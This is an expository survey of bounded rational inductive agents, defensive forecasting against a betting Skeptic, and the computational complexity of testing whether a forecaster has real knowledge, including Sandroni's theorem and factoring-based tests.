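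To see why, suppose the agent did run in $O(g(t))$. A hypothesis could then run the agent's program to compute its choice. Whenever the agent's estimate is below 1 and it has another option, the hypothesis recommends an option the agent won't choose and promises 1. In all other rounds it promises 0. This hypothesis also runs in $O(g(t))$, so the agent has to cover it. The agent rejects it infinitely often but never takes its recommendation in the rounds where it promises 1. Tests in the other rounds can't lower its record, because no reward is below 0. The record therefore never falls, so the agent isn't a BRIA. The same argument without time limits shows that no computable agent can cover all computable hypotheses.

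The agent therefore needs more computation than the hypotheses it covers, but the extra factor can grow as slowly as we like. A small factor slows learning, because an agent that runs only eight hypotheses after $10^{100}$ rounds has ignored almost all the others until then.

Oesterheld says logical induction needs much more compute than the auction mainly because it has to search for balancing prices, while the auction only has to find the highest number in a list.

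### Payoffs the agent can secure

If an efficient program can, in every round, identify an option that pays at least $L_t$ and compute $L_t$, then a BRIA that covers all efficient hypotheses has an average reward at least as high as the average of $L_t$, up to an error that shrinks to zero over time. The proof is the same as for the sure payment $x_t$, because a hypothesis can recommend this option and promise $L_t$, and the option always pays at least that much.

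This protects the agent from Dutch books in the limit. If it can always decline to bet, its average loss from betting must shrink to zero. But its total loss can still grow without limit, because an exploiter could take the same amount from it in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on while the average loss approaches zero. Logical induction doesn't allow an efficient trader to do this.

The guarantee also treats each round separately. In the interview, Oesterheld gave the example of a blue box that gives a high reward now but lowers the agent's rewards for the next 1,000 rounds. Under the theory, the agent should maximize only the current round's reward, so it should take the box. An exploiter could therefore offer the agent a small reward now in return for a larger loss later.

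One way to extend the theory would be to also pay each auction's winner a share of later rewards. But a hypothesis with a long plan would then have to lower its bid, because others might win auctions before the plan is finished. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes an older design, the Hayek machine, in which each winner pays its bid to the previous winner, so a program can profit from setting up a reward that another program collects.

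This can still undervalue a good plan. Suppose a plan will pay 15 or 5, depending on a coin toss halfway through, so it is worth 10 on average. If a rival buys out the plan for just over 10 after heads and leaves it alone after tails, the original bidder gets only about 7.50 on average. Competition among several rivals would push the price after heads towards 15, but there may be only one rival.

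The theory also doesn't show that the agent's probabilities are coherent. A BRIA estimates only the reward of the option it takes, so it has no prices for the bets it declines. We could ask it every day for the most it would pay for a bet on a coin toss, and it would learn to answer 0.5 nearly every time. But Oesterheld told Filan that it would also give every other possible answer infinitely often, including 1, because it has to keep testing other hypotheses. These exceptions would become rarer, but its prices would not converge the way a logical inductor's do. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could guarantee the coherence that logical induction has in the limit.

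## Defensive forecasting

Suppose a forecaster announces every morning that the chance of rain is 0.9, and it never rains. Nobody can make a Dutch book from these forecasts, because each price concerns a different day and any price from 0 to 1 is coherent for a single uncertain event. But anyone who sold the forecaster a bet on rain each day would have made money every day.

Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk built a theory of probability on this idea in a 2001 book. Their theory, game-theoretic probability, judges forecasts by how much an exploiter can win from them without risking bankruptcy. In 2004 they and Akimichi Takemura found that a forecaster who knows how the exploiter will bet can usually choose forecasts from which the exploiter gains nothing. They called this method defensive forecasting.

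### Betting against a forecaster

The game has three players. Forecaster is the agent, Skeptic is the exploiter, and Reality decides what happens. Skeptic starts with a capital of $K_0 = 1$. In round $n$, Forecaster announces a probability $p_n$, Skeptic chooses a stake $s_n$, and Reality reveals $y_n$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A positive stake means that Skeptic buys bets at the price $p_n$, and a negative stake means that it sells them. Its capital becomes

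$$K_n = K_{n-1} + s_n\,(y_n - p_n).$$

Skeptic must never bet so much that its capital could fall below zero. With a capital of 1 and a price of 0.8, for example, it can buy at most 1.25 bets or sell at most 5.

If the forecasts are the true probabilities, every bet has an expected gain of zero, so Skeptic's expected capital stays at 1. Since its capital is never negative, the chance of ending with 100 or more is at most 1 in 100, because a higher chance would push the expected capital above 1. If Skeptic turns 1 into 100, therefore, either the forecasts were wrong or something very unlikely happened. This argument needs the ban on risking bankruptcy. Without it, Skeptic could double its stakes after each loss and almost always come out ahead, even against perfect forecasts.

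Shafer (2008), in *Using game-theoretic probability for probability judgment*, traces this reasoning to Antoine Cournot, who wrote in 1843 that probability theory connects to the world only through the prediction that events of extremely small probability don't happen. In 1939 Jean Ville restated this as the gambling principle that nobody will multiply the capital they risk by a large factor.

Ville also gave a strategy for testing whether a coin is fair. Skeptic bets on whichever side has come up more often so far, and after $n$ tosses with $r$ heads its capital is

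$$K_n = \frac{2^n\, r!\,(n-r)!}{(n+1)!}.$$

After 100 tosses, Skeptic has about 427 if there were 70 heads but 0.12 if there were 50. Ville proved that betting can replace any ordinary statistical test of a probability distribution. If the distribution gives an event a probability below 0.01, Skeptic has a strategy that turns 1 into more than 100 whenever the event happens.

### Forecasts that change over time

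A forecaster may also announce probabilities for the whole future and revise them every day. Vovk (2024), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, shows that a ban on Dutch books over time doesn't constrain how one day's forecasts relate to the next day's. Suppose that on Monday a forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 to rain on Tuesday and 0.4 to rain on both Tuesday and Wednesday. By Bayes' rule, if it rains on Tuesday, the probability of rain on Wednesday should be 0.8. It rains on Tuesday, but the forecaster announces 0.3 for Wednesday.

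The forecasts may be consistent despite appearances, because the forecaster may have learned more than that it rained. Perhaps it thought on Monday that, if Tuesday was wet, there was a 10% chance of a satellite image that would lower its probability for Wednesday to 0.3. In the other 90% of cases, the probability would be about 0.856. The weighted average is 0.8, as Bayes' rule requires. Vovk proves that an explanation of this kind fits any series of forecasts, provided the forecaster never gives a possible future a probability of zero. An exploiter who bet on Monday that the forecast for Wednesday would fall made money but could have lost money.

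*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* derives a sure loss from bad updating, but its exploiter knows in advance which probabilities the agent will adopt after each possible piece of evidence. Nobody could list everything a weather service might learn from stations around the world. Vovk adds that a forecaster with limited computation may also have reason to depart from Bayes' rule because it is still processing earlier information. Hacking had objected in 1967 that the rule ignores the time and effort that thinking takes.

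Vovk therefore uses a betting test here too. Each day Skeptic buys and sells bets on the whole future at the current prices, and the next day it closes them out at the new prices. Part of its gain or loss comes from the difference between the new forecasts and the ones Bayes' rule would give. A single fall from 0.8 to 0.3 is weak evidence against the forecaster. But if Skeptic can predict the direction of the forecaster's departures from Bayes' rule day after day, it can multiply its capital many times.

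### Forecasts that Skeptic can't beat

Suppose Skeptic has to reveal its plan for the round before Forecaster moves. The plan is a function $S(p)$ that gives Skeptic's stake for every forecast $p$ Forecaster might announce. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer prove in *Defensive Forecasting* that if $S$ is continuous, Forecaster can prevent Skeptic's capital from rising, whatever Reality does.

If $S(p) = 0$ for some forecast $p$, Forecaster announces it, and Skeptic bets nothing and gains nothing. Otherwise, $S$ is positive everywhere or negative everywhere, because a continuous function can't change sign without passing through zero. If $S$ is always positive, Skeptic will buy, so Forecaster announces 1. Skeptic then pays 1 for each bet and gets back at most 1. If $S$ is always negative, Skeptic will sell, so Forecaster announces 0, and Skeptic sells each bet at a price of 0.

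For example, suppose rain has been more common than forecast, so Skeptic plans to buy 0.2 bets on rain at any price. It also thinks high forecasts have tended to be too high, so it plans to sell $0.5p^2$ bets at price $p$. Its stake is $S(p) = 0.2 - 0.5p^2$.

| Forecast | Skeptic's stake | Gain if it rains | Gain if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.0375 | −0.0375 |
| 0.632 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
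| 0.8 | −0.12 | −0.024 | 0.096 |

Forecaster should announce the square root of 0.4, or about 0.632. It can find this number by bisection, without algebra. At 0.5 the stake is positive, so the zero lies between 0.5 and 1. At 0.75 it is negative, so the zero lies between 0.5 and 0.75. At 0.625 it is positive again. Each evaluation of Skeptic's strategy halves the interval, so 10 evaluations narrow it to about a thousandth and 20 to about a millionth.

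After 10 evaluations, the stake at the midpoint of the remaining interval is at most about 0.0003 in this example. Such small stakes could still add up over many rounds. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, explain that approximate zeros suffice if Forecaster makes them more precise as the game goes on. If Forecaster keeps the stake below $1/t^2$ in round $t$, Skeptic's total gain over all rounds stays below 1.65. This takes about 40 evaluations in the millionth round with stake functions like the one above, and more with steeper functions.

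### From a law of probability to an algorithm

Forecaster can defend against many tests at once by combining them into a single Skeptic. It divides the starting capital of 1 among the tests, uses each share to fund one test's bets, and adds up the stakes. The total stake is continuous if each test's stake is. With infinitely many tests, the shares must also shrink fast enough. The total capital never rises above 1 and no test's capital is negative, so a test that starts with a share of 0.01 can never multiply its money by more than 100. The logical induction algorithm pools its traders in much the same way.

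Vovk and colleagues apply this to the strong law of large numbers. If the forecasts are the true probabilities, this law says that the average difference between outcomes and forecasts converges to zero. To test it, Skeptic can split its capital into two halves. Each round it spends one half on bets worth a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of what that half has become, always buying, and does the same with the other half, always selling. After $n$ rounds the buying half is worth

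$$\tfrac12 \prod_{i \le n} \bigl(1 + \varepsilon(y_i - p_i)\bigr).$$

Defensive forecasting keeps this at or below 1, so the product is at most 2. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that $\ln(1+t) \ge t - t^2$ when $t$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, gives

$$\frac1n \sum_{i\le n}(y_i-p_i) \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{\varepsilon n} + \varepsilon.$$

The selling half gives the same bound in the other direction. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the average forecast is within 0.017 of the frequency of rain after 10,000 days. Pooling strategies with ever smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the difference converge to zero.

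However, this produces useless forecasts. Skeptic's stake doesn't depend on the current forecast, so Forecaster always announces 0 or 1. Perdomo and Recht show that a simple version of the method predicts that each day will be like the day before. Its average forecast is then within $1/n$ of the frequency of rain. Vovk (2006) notes in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction* that this is much closer than the true probabilities would get. Yet if wet and dry days alternate, every forecast after the first is wrong.

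A more useful test is calibration, which requires that it rain on about 30% of the days when the forecast is near 30%, and so on for every other value. Skeptic can run a separate pair of strategies for each value, with stakes that fade smoothly to zero as the forecast moves away from it. When the stakes are a very small share of capital, the pooled stake in round $n$ is approximately proportional to

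$$S_n(p) = \sum_{i<n} e^{-(p-p_i)^2/4\sigma^2}\,(y_i-p_i),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how close two forecasts must be to count as similar. This adds up the past errors, with the most weight on days when the forecast was close to $p$. If it has rained too often on days with forecasts near 0.3 and too rarely on days with forecasts near 0.7, the sum is positive near 0.3 and negative near 0.7, and Forecaster picks a value in between at which the errors cancel. Vovk and colleagues call this the K29 algorithm, after a 1929 proof by Andrei Kolmogorov.

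The researchers tried K29 on simulated data, with $\sigma = 0.01$ and 10 steps of bisection per forecast. On 1,000 random bits, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which are roughly the share of 1s so far. They then added 1,000 0s followed by 1,000 1s. K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly once the 0s began, then rose again when the 1s began, but lingered around 0.5. Laplace's rule weights all past bits equally, so its forecast would still have been about 0.25 after the last 0 and only 0.5 after the last 1. This was a small demonstration, with a single random sequence and a pattern the researchers had chosen. Even the last of the 3,000 forecasts required summing only about 30,000 terms.

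Calibrated forecasts can still ignore useful information. If wet and dry days alternate, forecasting a 0.5 probability of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. To use the ignored information, the forecaster gives more weight to past days that resemble today in other respects, such as the season or the previous day's weather, as well as to days with similar forecasts. The same method can produce multicalibration, which is calibration within each of many groups.

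### Tests with sudden jumps

The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 1985 that no method of forecasting can be calibrated on every sequence. Suppose Reality makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and keeps it dry otherwise. The forecasts are then miscalibrated, and Skeptic can gain at least 0.5 every round by buying one bet on rain when the forecast is below 0.5 and selling one when it isn't. If the forecasts come from a computer program, another program could predict this sequence perfectly by running the first one. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar construction in 1963 to argue that no computable method of prediction can learn every computable pattern.

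Dawid's Skeptic jumps from buying to selling at 0.5, so its stake is never zero. If the stake instead fell steadily from 1 to −1 as the forecast rose from 0.49 to 0.51, Forecaster could announce 0.5 and lose nothing. When Forecaster plays against a pool of continuous calibration tests, Dawid's Reality drives the forecasts towards 0.5. The forecasts are still strictly miscalibrated, because it rains only when they are slightly below 0.5, but nobody who reads them to a limited number of decimal places can detect this.

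Vovk calls the restriction to continuous strategies a "cheat", though a natural one, since a computer working with ever better approximations of a number can't always tell whether it is exactly 0.5. Logical induction also restricts its traders to continuous strategies, for a similar reason.

The other cheat is to randomise, which Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra introduced in 1998. Forecaster announces a set of possible forecasts with their probabilities, Reality chooses the outcome, and then a random number generator picks the forecast. Against Dawid's Skeptic, Forecaster could toss a coin between 0.499 and 0.5. Skeptic buys at 0.499 and sells at 0.5, so it gains only 0.0005 on average whether or not it rains. If Reality could see the result of the toss before choosing the outcome, Skeptic would again win about 0.5 every time.

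In *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, Vovk (2007) derives the randomised method from the continuous one. He replaces Skeptic's gain at each forecast with a weighted average of its gains at nearby forecasts, choosing weights that change smoothly. The averaged gain has no jumps, so Forecaster can find a point where it is at most slightly above zero for every outcome. Forecaster then draws its forecast from the values near that point, using the weights as probabilities. For a yes-or-no event, two values are enough, and they can be as close together as Forecaster likes.

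Skeptic may still get lucky with the random draws, so Vovk has Forecaster bet against the random number generator so that Forecaster's winnings nearly keep pace with Skeptic's. If Skeptic becomes very rich, so does Forecaster, which is evidence that the random numbers weren't random.

The possible forecasts must move closer together over time. If they stayed 0.001 apart in the example above, Skeptic would keep its average gain of 0.0005 per round and could eventually become rich by betting a small share of its capital. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) proves more generally that randomised forecasts can pass every test on a list only if Forecaster computes them with ever greater precision, and that at any fixed level of precision they fail some test.

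A forecaster who has to publish round numbers can randomise the rounding. If it publishes multiples of 0.05 and the defensive forecast is 0.89, it announces 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2. Perdomo and Recht prove that this gives approximately calibrated forecasts even when calibration is checked separately at each published value. The best grid of values depends on the number of rounds. For $T$ rounds they suggest about $T^{1/3}$ steps, or 100 steps for a million rounds, and the total calibration error at any published value then grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$.

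### Levin's neutral measures

In 1976, Leonid Levin published the main idea behind the continuous version of defensive forecasting. Vovk's *Predictions as statements and decisions* describes Levin's result in terms of tests that score an outcome $\omega$ under a probability distribution $P$. The score $t(\omega, P)$ is never negative, and its average under $P$ is at most 1. A high score is evidence against $P$, just as a large capital for Skeptic is. Levin proved that for any such test that meets a weak continuity condition, there is a distribution under which no outcome scores above 1.

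The proof is short when there are only two outcomes, rain and no rain. Let $p$ be the probability of rain. For every $p$, the average score is at most 1, so at least one outcome scores at most 1. When $p = 1$ this must be rain, and when $p = 0$ it must be no rain. So the set of $p$ where rain scores at most 1 and the set where no rain scores at most 1 are both non-empty, and together they cover the interval from 0 to 1. The continuity condition ensures that each set includes its boundary points. Two such sets can't cover the interval without overlapping, and at any $p$ in the overlap neither outcome scores above 1.

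Peter Gács later showed that one universal test is, up to a constant factor, at least as strict as every other test in a broad class. By Levin's theorem, there is a distribution, called a neutral measure, that this test never rejects, whatever the outcome. A neutral measure would be the ideal defensive forecast, but Gács proved that in general no program can compute one, or even approximate one steadily from above or below.

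Defensive forecasting avoids this problem by handling a particular computable test, one round at a time. Foster and Vohra developed their randomised version without knowing of Levin's work. Sham Kakade and Foster rediscovered the continuous version in 2004, as did Takemura.

### What Forecaster has to know and compute

Forecaster needs to know Skeptic's strategy, or at least be able to find out Skeptic's stake for any forecast it might announce, but it doesn't need a theory of the weather. Knowing the strategy can also reveal what Skeptic knows. Suppose the outcomes are bits from a pseudorandom generator, and Skeptic has worked out the seed. If the next bit is 1, Skeptic plans to buy at any price, so Forecaster sees that the stake is positive for every forecast and announces 1.

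This defence takes modest computation. If Skeptic needs $g$ steps to compute a stake, 20 evaluations take $20g$ steps, plus a little bookkeeping. If Forecaster knows only that Skeptic will use one of 1,000 programs, it can pool them all, which multiplies the computation by about 1,000. It has no guarantee against a program outside the pool, including any program that takes too long for it to run. Like the agent of Oesterheld and colleagues, Forecaster needs more computation than the opponents it covers, and how much more depends mainly on how many it covers.

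Bisection works because Forecaster only has to find one number, whereas the logical induction algorithm has to set many related prices together. Other kinds of test can also be easy to run but hard to pass.

### Good records and good decisions

Perdomo and Recht describe this kind of forecasting as bookkeeping, since each forecast corrects past errors and the guarantees hold even if past outcomes don't help predict future ones. They show that an agent can still use such forecasts to make decisions by taking, in each round, the action that would be best if the forecast were the true probability. If each action's loss differs by at most 1 between the two outcomes, and a continuity condition holds, then after 10,000 rounds the agent's average loss is at most about 0.03 above that of the best single action in hindsight.

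*Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (Vovk, 2007) shows that defensive forecasting can also compete with a group of $N$ experts, keeping Forecaster's total squared error at most $(\ln N)/2$ above the best expert's. With 1,000 experts, this bound is about 3.5, however many rounds they play. The result holds even if the experts' advice depends continuously on Forecaster's prediction. For instance, an expert might always advise moving the forecast a little closer to 0.5, which could help a forecaster who tends to be overconfident.

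These guarantees are only as good as the test or the experts. Perdomo and Recht show that some tests are too easy to game. Suppose a forecaster must name a temperature each day so that the actual temperature is at or below it on 90% of days. It can name the highest possible temperature on nine days out of ten and something below the lowest possible temperature on the tenth. This meets the 90% target without any temperature measurements. Stricter tests rule out this trick by also checking the record within chosen sets of cases.

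Recent work extends the method to harder settings. Perdomo and Recht cite two papers from 2025, one by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues on prediction in evolving networks and one by Perdomo on social events that the forecasts influence. The basic theorem still holds when forecasts influence outcomes, since Reality may choose its move after seeing the forecast, but this influence can be a problem for decisions.

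In an example from Vovk's 2006 talk, an agent chooses 0 or 1 each round, and Reality then copies its choice. The agent loses 1 if both choose 0, nothing if both choose 1, and 2 if they differ. Suppose the agent is sure that Reality will always choose 0. It therefore chooses 0, Reality does the same, and the forecast comes true. Skeptic can never win money from this agent, yet the agent loses 1 every round when it could lose nothing by choosing 1. The theory of Oesterheld and colleagues rules this out, because an agent that meets their criterion must keep testing a hypothesis that recommends 1 until it accepts the hypothesis's promise.

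## Forecast tests that demand great computing power

Defensive forecasting protects a forecaster from a gambler whose bets it can compute in advance. An employer who wants to know whether a forecaster has any knowledge might instead collect several months of forecasts and outcomes before deciding. In 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass any reasonable test of this kind. Later results show that the forecaster may need an enormous amount of computation to do so.

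### Passing without knowledge

These definitions follow *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006). A test takes $n$ days of forecasts and outcomes, then passes or fails the forecaster. It *passes the truth* with probability $1-\varepsilon$ if, whatever the true probabilities are, a forecaster who announces them passes with at least that probability. A forecaster *ignorantly passes* the test if, on every possible sequence of outcomes, it passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ over its own random choice of forecasts. By Sandroni's theorem, if a test passes the truth with probability $1-\varepsilon$, some forecaster can ignorantly pass it.

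*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) explains the proof as a game between a forecaster that wants to pass the test and Reality, which wants the forecaster to fail. Suppose Reality had to go first and reveal how it would choose the outcomes, including the odds of any lottery it would use. A lottery over probability distributions is itself a probability distribution, so the forecaster could work out the true probability for each day, announce it and pass. The minimax theorem implies that the forecaster can do just as well by committing first, provided it can randomise. Some way of randomising its forecasts therefore works against every sequence.

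*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives an example of how randomising spreads a forecaster's risk of failure across sequences. A tester passes the forecaster if the forecasts over 10 days gave the actual sequence a probability above 1/1,024, the probability a fair coin would give it. A forecaster that doesn't randomise must fail on some sequence, because its probabilities for the 1,024 sequences add up to 1 and can't all be above 1/1,024. A forecaster that randomises can pick one sequence at random, rule it out and give each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. It then fails only if the ruled-out sequence occurs, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance whatever the weather does. Sandroni's theorem doesn't cover this test, which would fail a forecaster who correctly announced a fair coin.

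*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) extends the theorem to tests with no deadline, which can fail the forecaster on any day, as long as they use only the outcomes so far and the forecasts actually made. Keeping the test secret may not prevent manipulation either. Foster and Vohra point out that a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random draw from several known tests, and if each of those tests passes a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, so does their mixture.

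A tester can avoid the limits set by Sandroni's theorem by knowing something about the world. Suppose the tester knows that the outcomes are tosses of a coin with a fixed bias, and the forecaster must name the bias at the start. The tester passes the forecaster if the share of heads in 20,000 tosses is within 0.01 of the named bias. A forecaster who knows the bias passes more than 99% of the time, but a forecaster who doesn't has no method of guessing that guarantees more than about a 1 in 50 chance of passing. The proof of the theorem fails here because a lottery over coins with different biases doesn't behave like a single coin with a fixed bias. Pomatto works out which kinds of prior knowledge are enough.

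The other way to avoid this result is to limit the forecaster's computing power. The theorem guarantees that a suitable way of randomising exists, but puts no limit on the computation needed to find or use it. If forecasts are multiples of 0.1, a rule for 10 days specifies one of 11 forecasts for each of 1,023 possible histories. There are about $10^{1065}$ such rules, and the forecaster has to pick one at random with the right probabilities.

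There are efficient ways to pass calibration tests, such as the methods of defensive forecasting. But Fortnow and Vohra showed that if factoring large numbers is hard, there are efficient tests that no efficient forecaster can pass.

### Tests that run the forecaster

Their first result concerns tests that use more computation than the forecaster. Suppose the forecaster is a deterministic program that takes $t(n)$ steps to make its forecast on day $n$. The tester runs the program to build a sequence $s^*$, choosing for each day the outcome with the lower forecast probability. Dawid's Reality chose outcomes in the same way to defeat calibration. The program gives each of these outcomes a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first $n$ of them together a probability of at most $2^{-n}$.

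A forecaster fails the test only if the actual outcomes match $s^*$ and the forecasts gave $s^*$ a total probability below $\varepsilon$. A forecaster who announces the true probabilities therefore has a chance of failing below $\varepsilon$, since failure requires $s^*$ to occur when its true probability was below $\varepsilon$. But if Reality always produces $s^*$, the program is certain to fail once $2^{-n}$ is below $\varepsilon$, which takes five days when $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The tester runs the program once for each day, so the test takes about $n$ times as long as a single forecast.

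One test can eventually defeat every program that runs in time $t(n)$, and it needs only polynomially more time than the programs do. The tester numbers the programs and targets one each day, in the order 1, then 1, 2, then 1, 2, 3, and so on, choosing an outcome to which that program gives a probability of at most 1/2. By day 10,000, the tester has targeted program 100 on 42 days, and the program has given the outcomes on those days a combined probability of at most 1 in 4 trillion. Fortnow and Vohra outline a version for programs that randomise, in which the tester picks the outcome that the program is more likely to underrate.

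They call this result unsurprising. Oesterheld and colleagues used a similar argument to show that their agent needs more computation than the hypotheses it covers.

### The factoring test

The more interesting tests need far less computation than the forecaster does. A record of wet and dry days is a string of bits, so it can encode a number $m$ followed by its prime factors, largest first. If it doesn't, the forecaster passes the factoring test. If it does, the tester multiplies the probabilities the forecaster gave to the bits of the factors, and the forecaster fails if the product is below $\varepsilon$.

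For example, let $\varepsilon$ be 0.05 and suppose that ten days of weather spell 1111 101 011, which is 15, 5 and 3 in binary. A forecaster that announced 0.5 every day gave the six bits of the factors a probability of 1/64, or about 0.016, so it fails. One that gave a probability of 0.9 to the right outcome on each of those six days gave them about 0.53, so it passes. (The full version also records how many times each prime divides $m$, so that each number has exactly one correct list.)

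The test passes the truth for the same reason as before. If the weather is a series of fair coin tosses, a forecaster who correctly announces 0.5 every day will fail if 101011 follows 1111, but the probability of this is only 1/64. In general, a truthful forecaster fails only when the correct factors appear despite having had a probability below $\varepsilon$. The argument relies on there being a single correct answer. If a puzzle had 1,000 solutions and Reality picked one at random, a forecaster who knew this would give each solution a probability of 0.001 and fail every time.

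Anyone with a program that ignorantly passes this test can use it to factor $m$. They give the program a record that encodes $m$, get its forecast for the next day, draw a bit that is 1 with the forecast probability, add the bit to the record and repeat. The program has to pass when the correct factors follow $m$, so it must give them a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, and each run therefore produces them with at least that probability. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, at least one of 90 runs produces the factors about 99% of the time, and multiplying each run's answer shows which is right. Fortnow and Vohra prove this for deterministic programs and note that the argument extends to randomised ones.

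The test itself runs in polynomial time, because multiplying numbers and checking that they are prime both do. With enough filler bits in the record, the running time is proportional to the record's length. Reality can pick two large primes at random, multiply them and publish the product followed by the primes, so it doesn't have to factor anything either. A forecaster that passed the test on these records could factor such products on average, which would break many of the codes now in use.

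Fortnow and Vohra go too far in suggesting that Sandroni's theorem therefore has little relevance to practical forecasting algorithms. The factoring test exposes ignorance only when the outcomes being forecast encode factorisations, and a charlatan who forecasts real rain will nearly always pass it. Hu and Shmaya (2013), in *Expressible inspections*, note that researchers have already found polynomial-time methods that let an ignorant forecaster pass the calibration tests people actually use.

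### Predicting a prover's answers

Fortnow and Vohra also built a test that requires solving PSPACE-hard problems. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes every problem in NP, and complexity theorists believe it also contains much harder ones.

The test relies on interactive proofs, in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with limited power that a claim is true. The verifier asks random questions and checks the answers, and has only a small chance of accepting a false claim. Adi Shamir showed in 1992 that every problem in PSPACE has such a proof.

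This time the weather spells out a claim followed by the answers and questions of an interactive proof. The test fails a forecaster if three things are true:

- The verifier would have accepted the answers.
- The forecaster gave each question a very low probability, as it should if the questions were random.
- The forecaster gave the answers a combined probability of at most $1/n$.

For nearly all random questions, the verifier accepts only one series of answers, so a truthful forecaster rarely fails. If the questions aren't random, the verifier might accept many series of answers, each with a low probability. The condition on the questions protects a truthful forecaster in that case.

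If a forecaster can ignorantly pass this test, answers drawn from its forecasts convince the verifier about once in every $n$ attempts when the claim is true, and hardly ever when it is false. So anyone who has the forecaster can determine which claims are true. But this Reality is less realistic than the one that multiplies primes, because it must be able to solve the hard problems itself to produce the prover's answers.

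Chang and Lyuu (2007) show in *Efficient Testing of Forecasts* that forecasters that randomise only once, by picking a deterministic program at the start and using it every day, aren't powerful enough for Sandroni's theorem.

### Tests without a deadline

Hu and Shmaya constructed a computable test that can fail a forecaster on any day. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, it passes a forecaster who gives the true probabilities. But for every computable forecaster, however long it takes to run, there is a computable Reality against which it fails the test with probability above $1-\varepsilon$.

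The tester goes through a numbered list of all programs. For program $m$, it looks for a sequence of outcomes $x_m$ that the program is very unlikely to predict well. If the record matches $x_m$, the tester fails any forecaster that gave $x_m$ a probability below $\varepsilon/2^{m+1}$. A truthful forecaster's chances of failing on each of these sequences add up to at most $\varepsilon$.

Some programs never finish running, and no general method can decide whether a given program will finish (the halting problem). A tester that waited for every program to finish would wait forever, so Hu and Shmaya's tester simulates the programs a little at a time. If a simulation finishes on day 1,000,000 and produces a sequence for the first ten days, the tester looks back at the record of those days and fails the forecaster then. This delay also lets the test run in polynomial time, because the tester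 can do a small amount of simulation each day, but it means that a failure may come extremely late.

If a computable test has a fixed deadline and passes the true probabilities, some computable forecaster can pass it. When forecasts and the probabilities of choosing them are limited to a fine enough grid, there are finitely many strategies, and a computer can try them all. Without a deadline, each forecast must leave the forecaster able to keep passing forever. A computer can rule out a plan by finding a day by which every way of continuing it fails, but if some continuation keeps passing, no such day exists and the search never ends.

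An oracle for the halting problem is an imaginary device that reveals whether any program finishes, so it would tell the forecaster whether the search ends. Hu and Shmaya prove that a forecaster with this oracle can pass any computable test that passes forecasters who give the true probabilities, with only a slightly higher chance of failing. If the tester has the oracle too, it can defeat every forecaster that has only the same oracle, so the forecaster needs a stronger one.

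### Worlds with limited computing power

Sandroni's forecaster has to cope with any Reality. Chung, Lui and Pass (2013), in *Can theories be tested?*, study the case where Reality's computing power is also limited. They call a test complete if a forecaster who knows Reality's distribution is likely to pass, and sound if an uninformed forecaster is unlikely to pass. Their main theorem is that if a polynomial-time algorithm generates the outcomes, then for every complete polynomial-time test there is an uninformed polynomial-time forecaster that passes with high probability.

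This seems to contradict the factoring result, because a polynomial-time program can pick two primes and publish their product before the primes. If the theorem covered this program, an efficient forecaster could factor the product. So unless factoring is easy, the theorem can't cover a Reality that withholds such information. The two results are compatible if Reality has to compute each day's probabilities from the public record.

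In that case, a forecaster could run many candidate programs and give more weight to those that have predicted well. With 1,000 programs that start with equal weights, the combined forecasts give the actual outcomes at least a thousandth of the probability that the right program gives them. The forecaster also needs more time than the test, because otherwise it would fail the test that runs all programs with a given time limit.

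### Checking answers and betting on them

In defensive forecasting, about 20 evaluations of a gambler's strategy each day were enough to keep the gambler from winning. The factoring test is also easy to run, yet passing it seems to require enormous computing power. The reason may be that a tester sees the factors before judging the forecasts, while a gambler must choose its stakes before the factors appear, so it would have to factor the number itself.

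The formal definitions support this explanation, but only when computation is limited. Vovk (2009), in *Prequential probability*, proves that tests and gamblers are equally powerful when computation is unlimited. If a test fails truthful forecasters with probability at most $\varepsilon$, then some gambler can start with capital barely more than $\varepsilon$, never risk bankruptcy, and have at least 1 whenever the test fails the forecaster.

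For the factoring test, this gambler waits for the number and then bets all its capital on the correct factors, one bit at a time. Each win at price $p$ multiplies its capital by $1/p$. If it starts with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and the forecaster announces 0.5 every day, it has 3.20 after the six bits of 5 and 3. Against the forecaster that gave each correct bit a probability of 0.9, it ends with only about 0.09. Its final capital is $\varepsilon$ divided by the probability that the forecaster gave to the factors, so it exceeds 1 exactly when the forecaster fails the test.

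But the gambler needs to know the first bit of the factors as soon as the number appears. Vovk's general proof computes the stakes backwards from the last day, and each step must account for every forecast that might come next. Even if forecasts are limited to multiples of 0.1, ten days have about 27 trillion possible records.

A cleverer gambler with continuous stakes would still have to factor. Suppose such a gambler were efficient, started with less than 1/2, and reached 1 whenever the forecaster failed the factoring test. A forecaster could then use defensive forecasting to keep the gambler's capital below 1. This forecaster would pass the test on every sequence without knowing anything about the world, and Fortnow and Vohra's argument would turn it into an efficient method of factoring.

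Converting bets into a test is easier. The tester replays the gambler's bets on the finished record and fails the forecaster if the gambler's capital has grown by a factor of $1/\varepsilon$. So if factoring is hard, efficient tests can detect errors that no efficient gambler with continuous stakes can reliably exploit.

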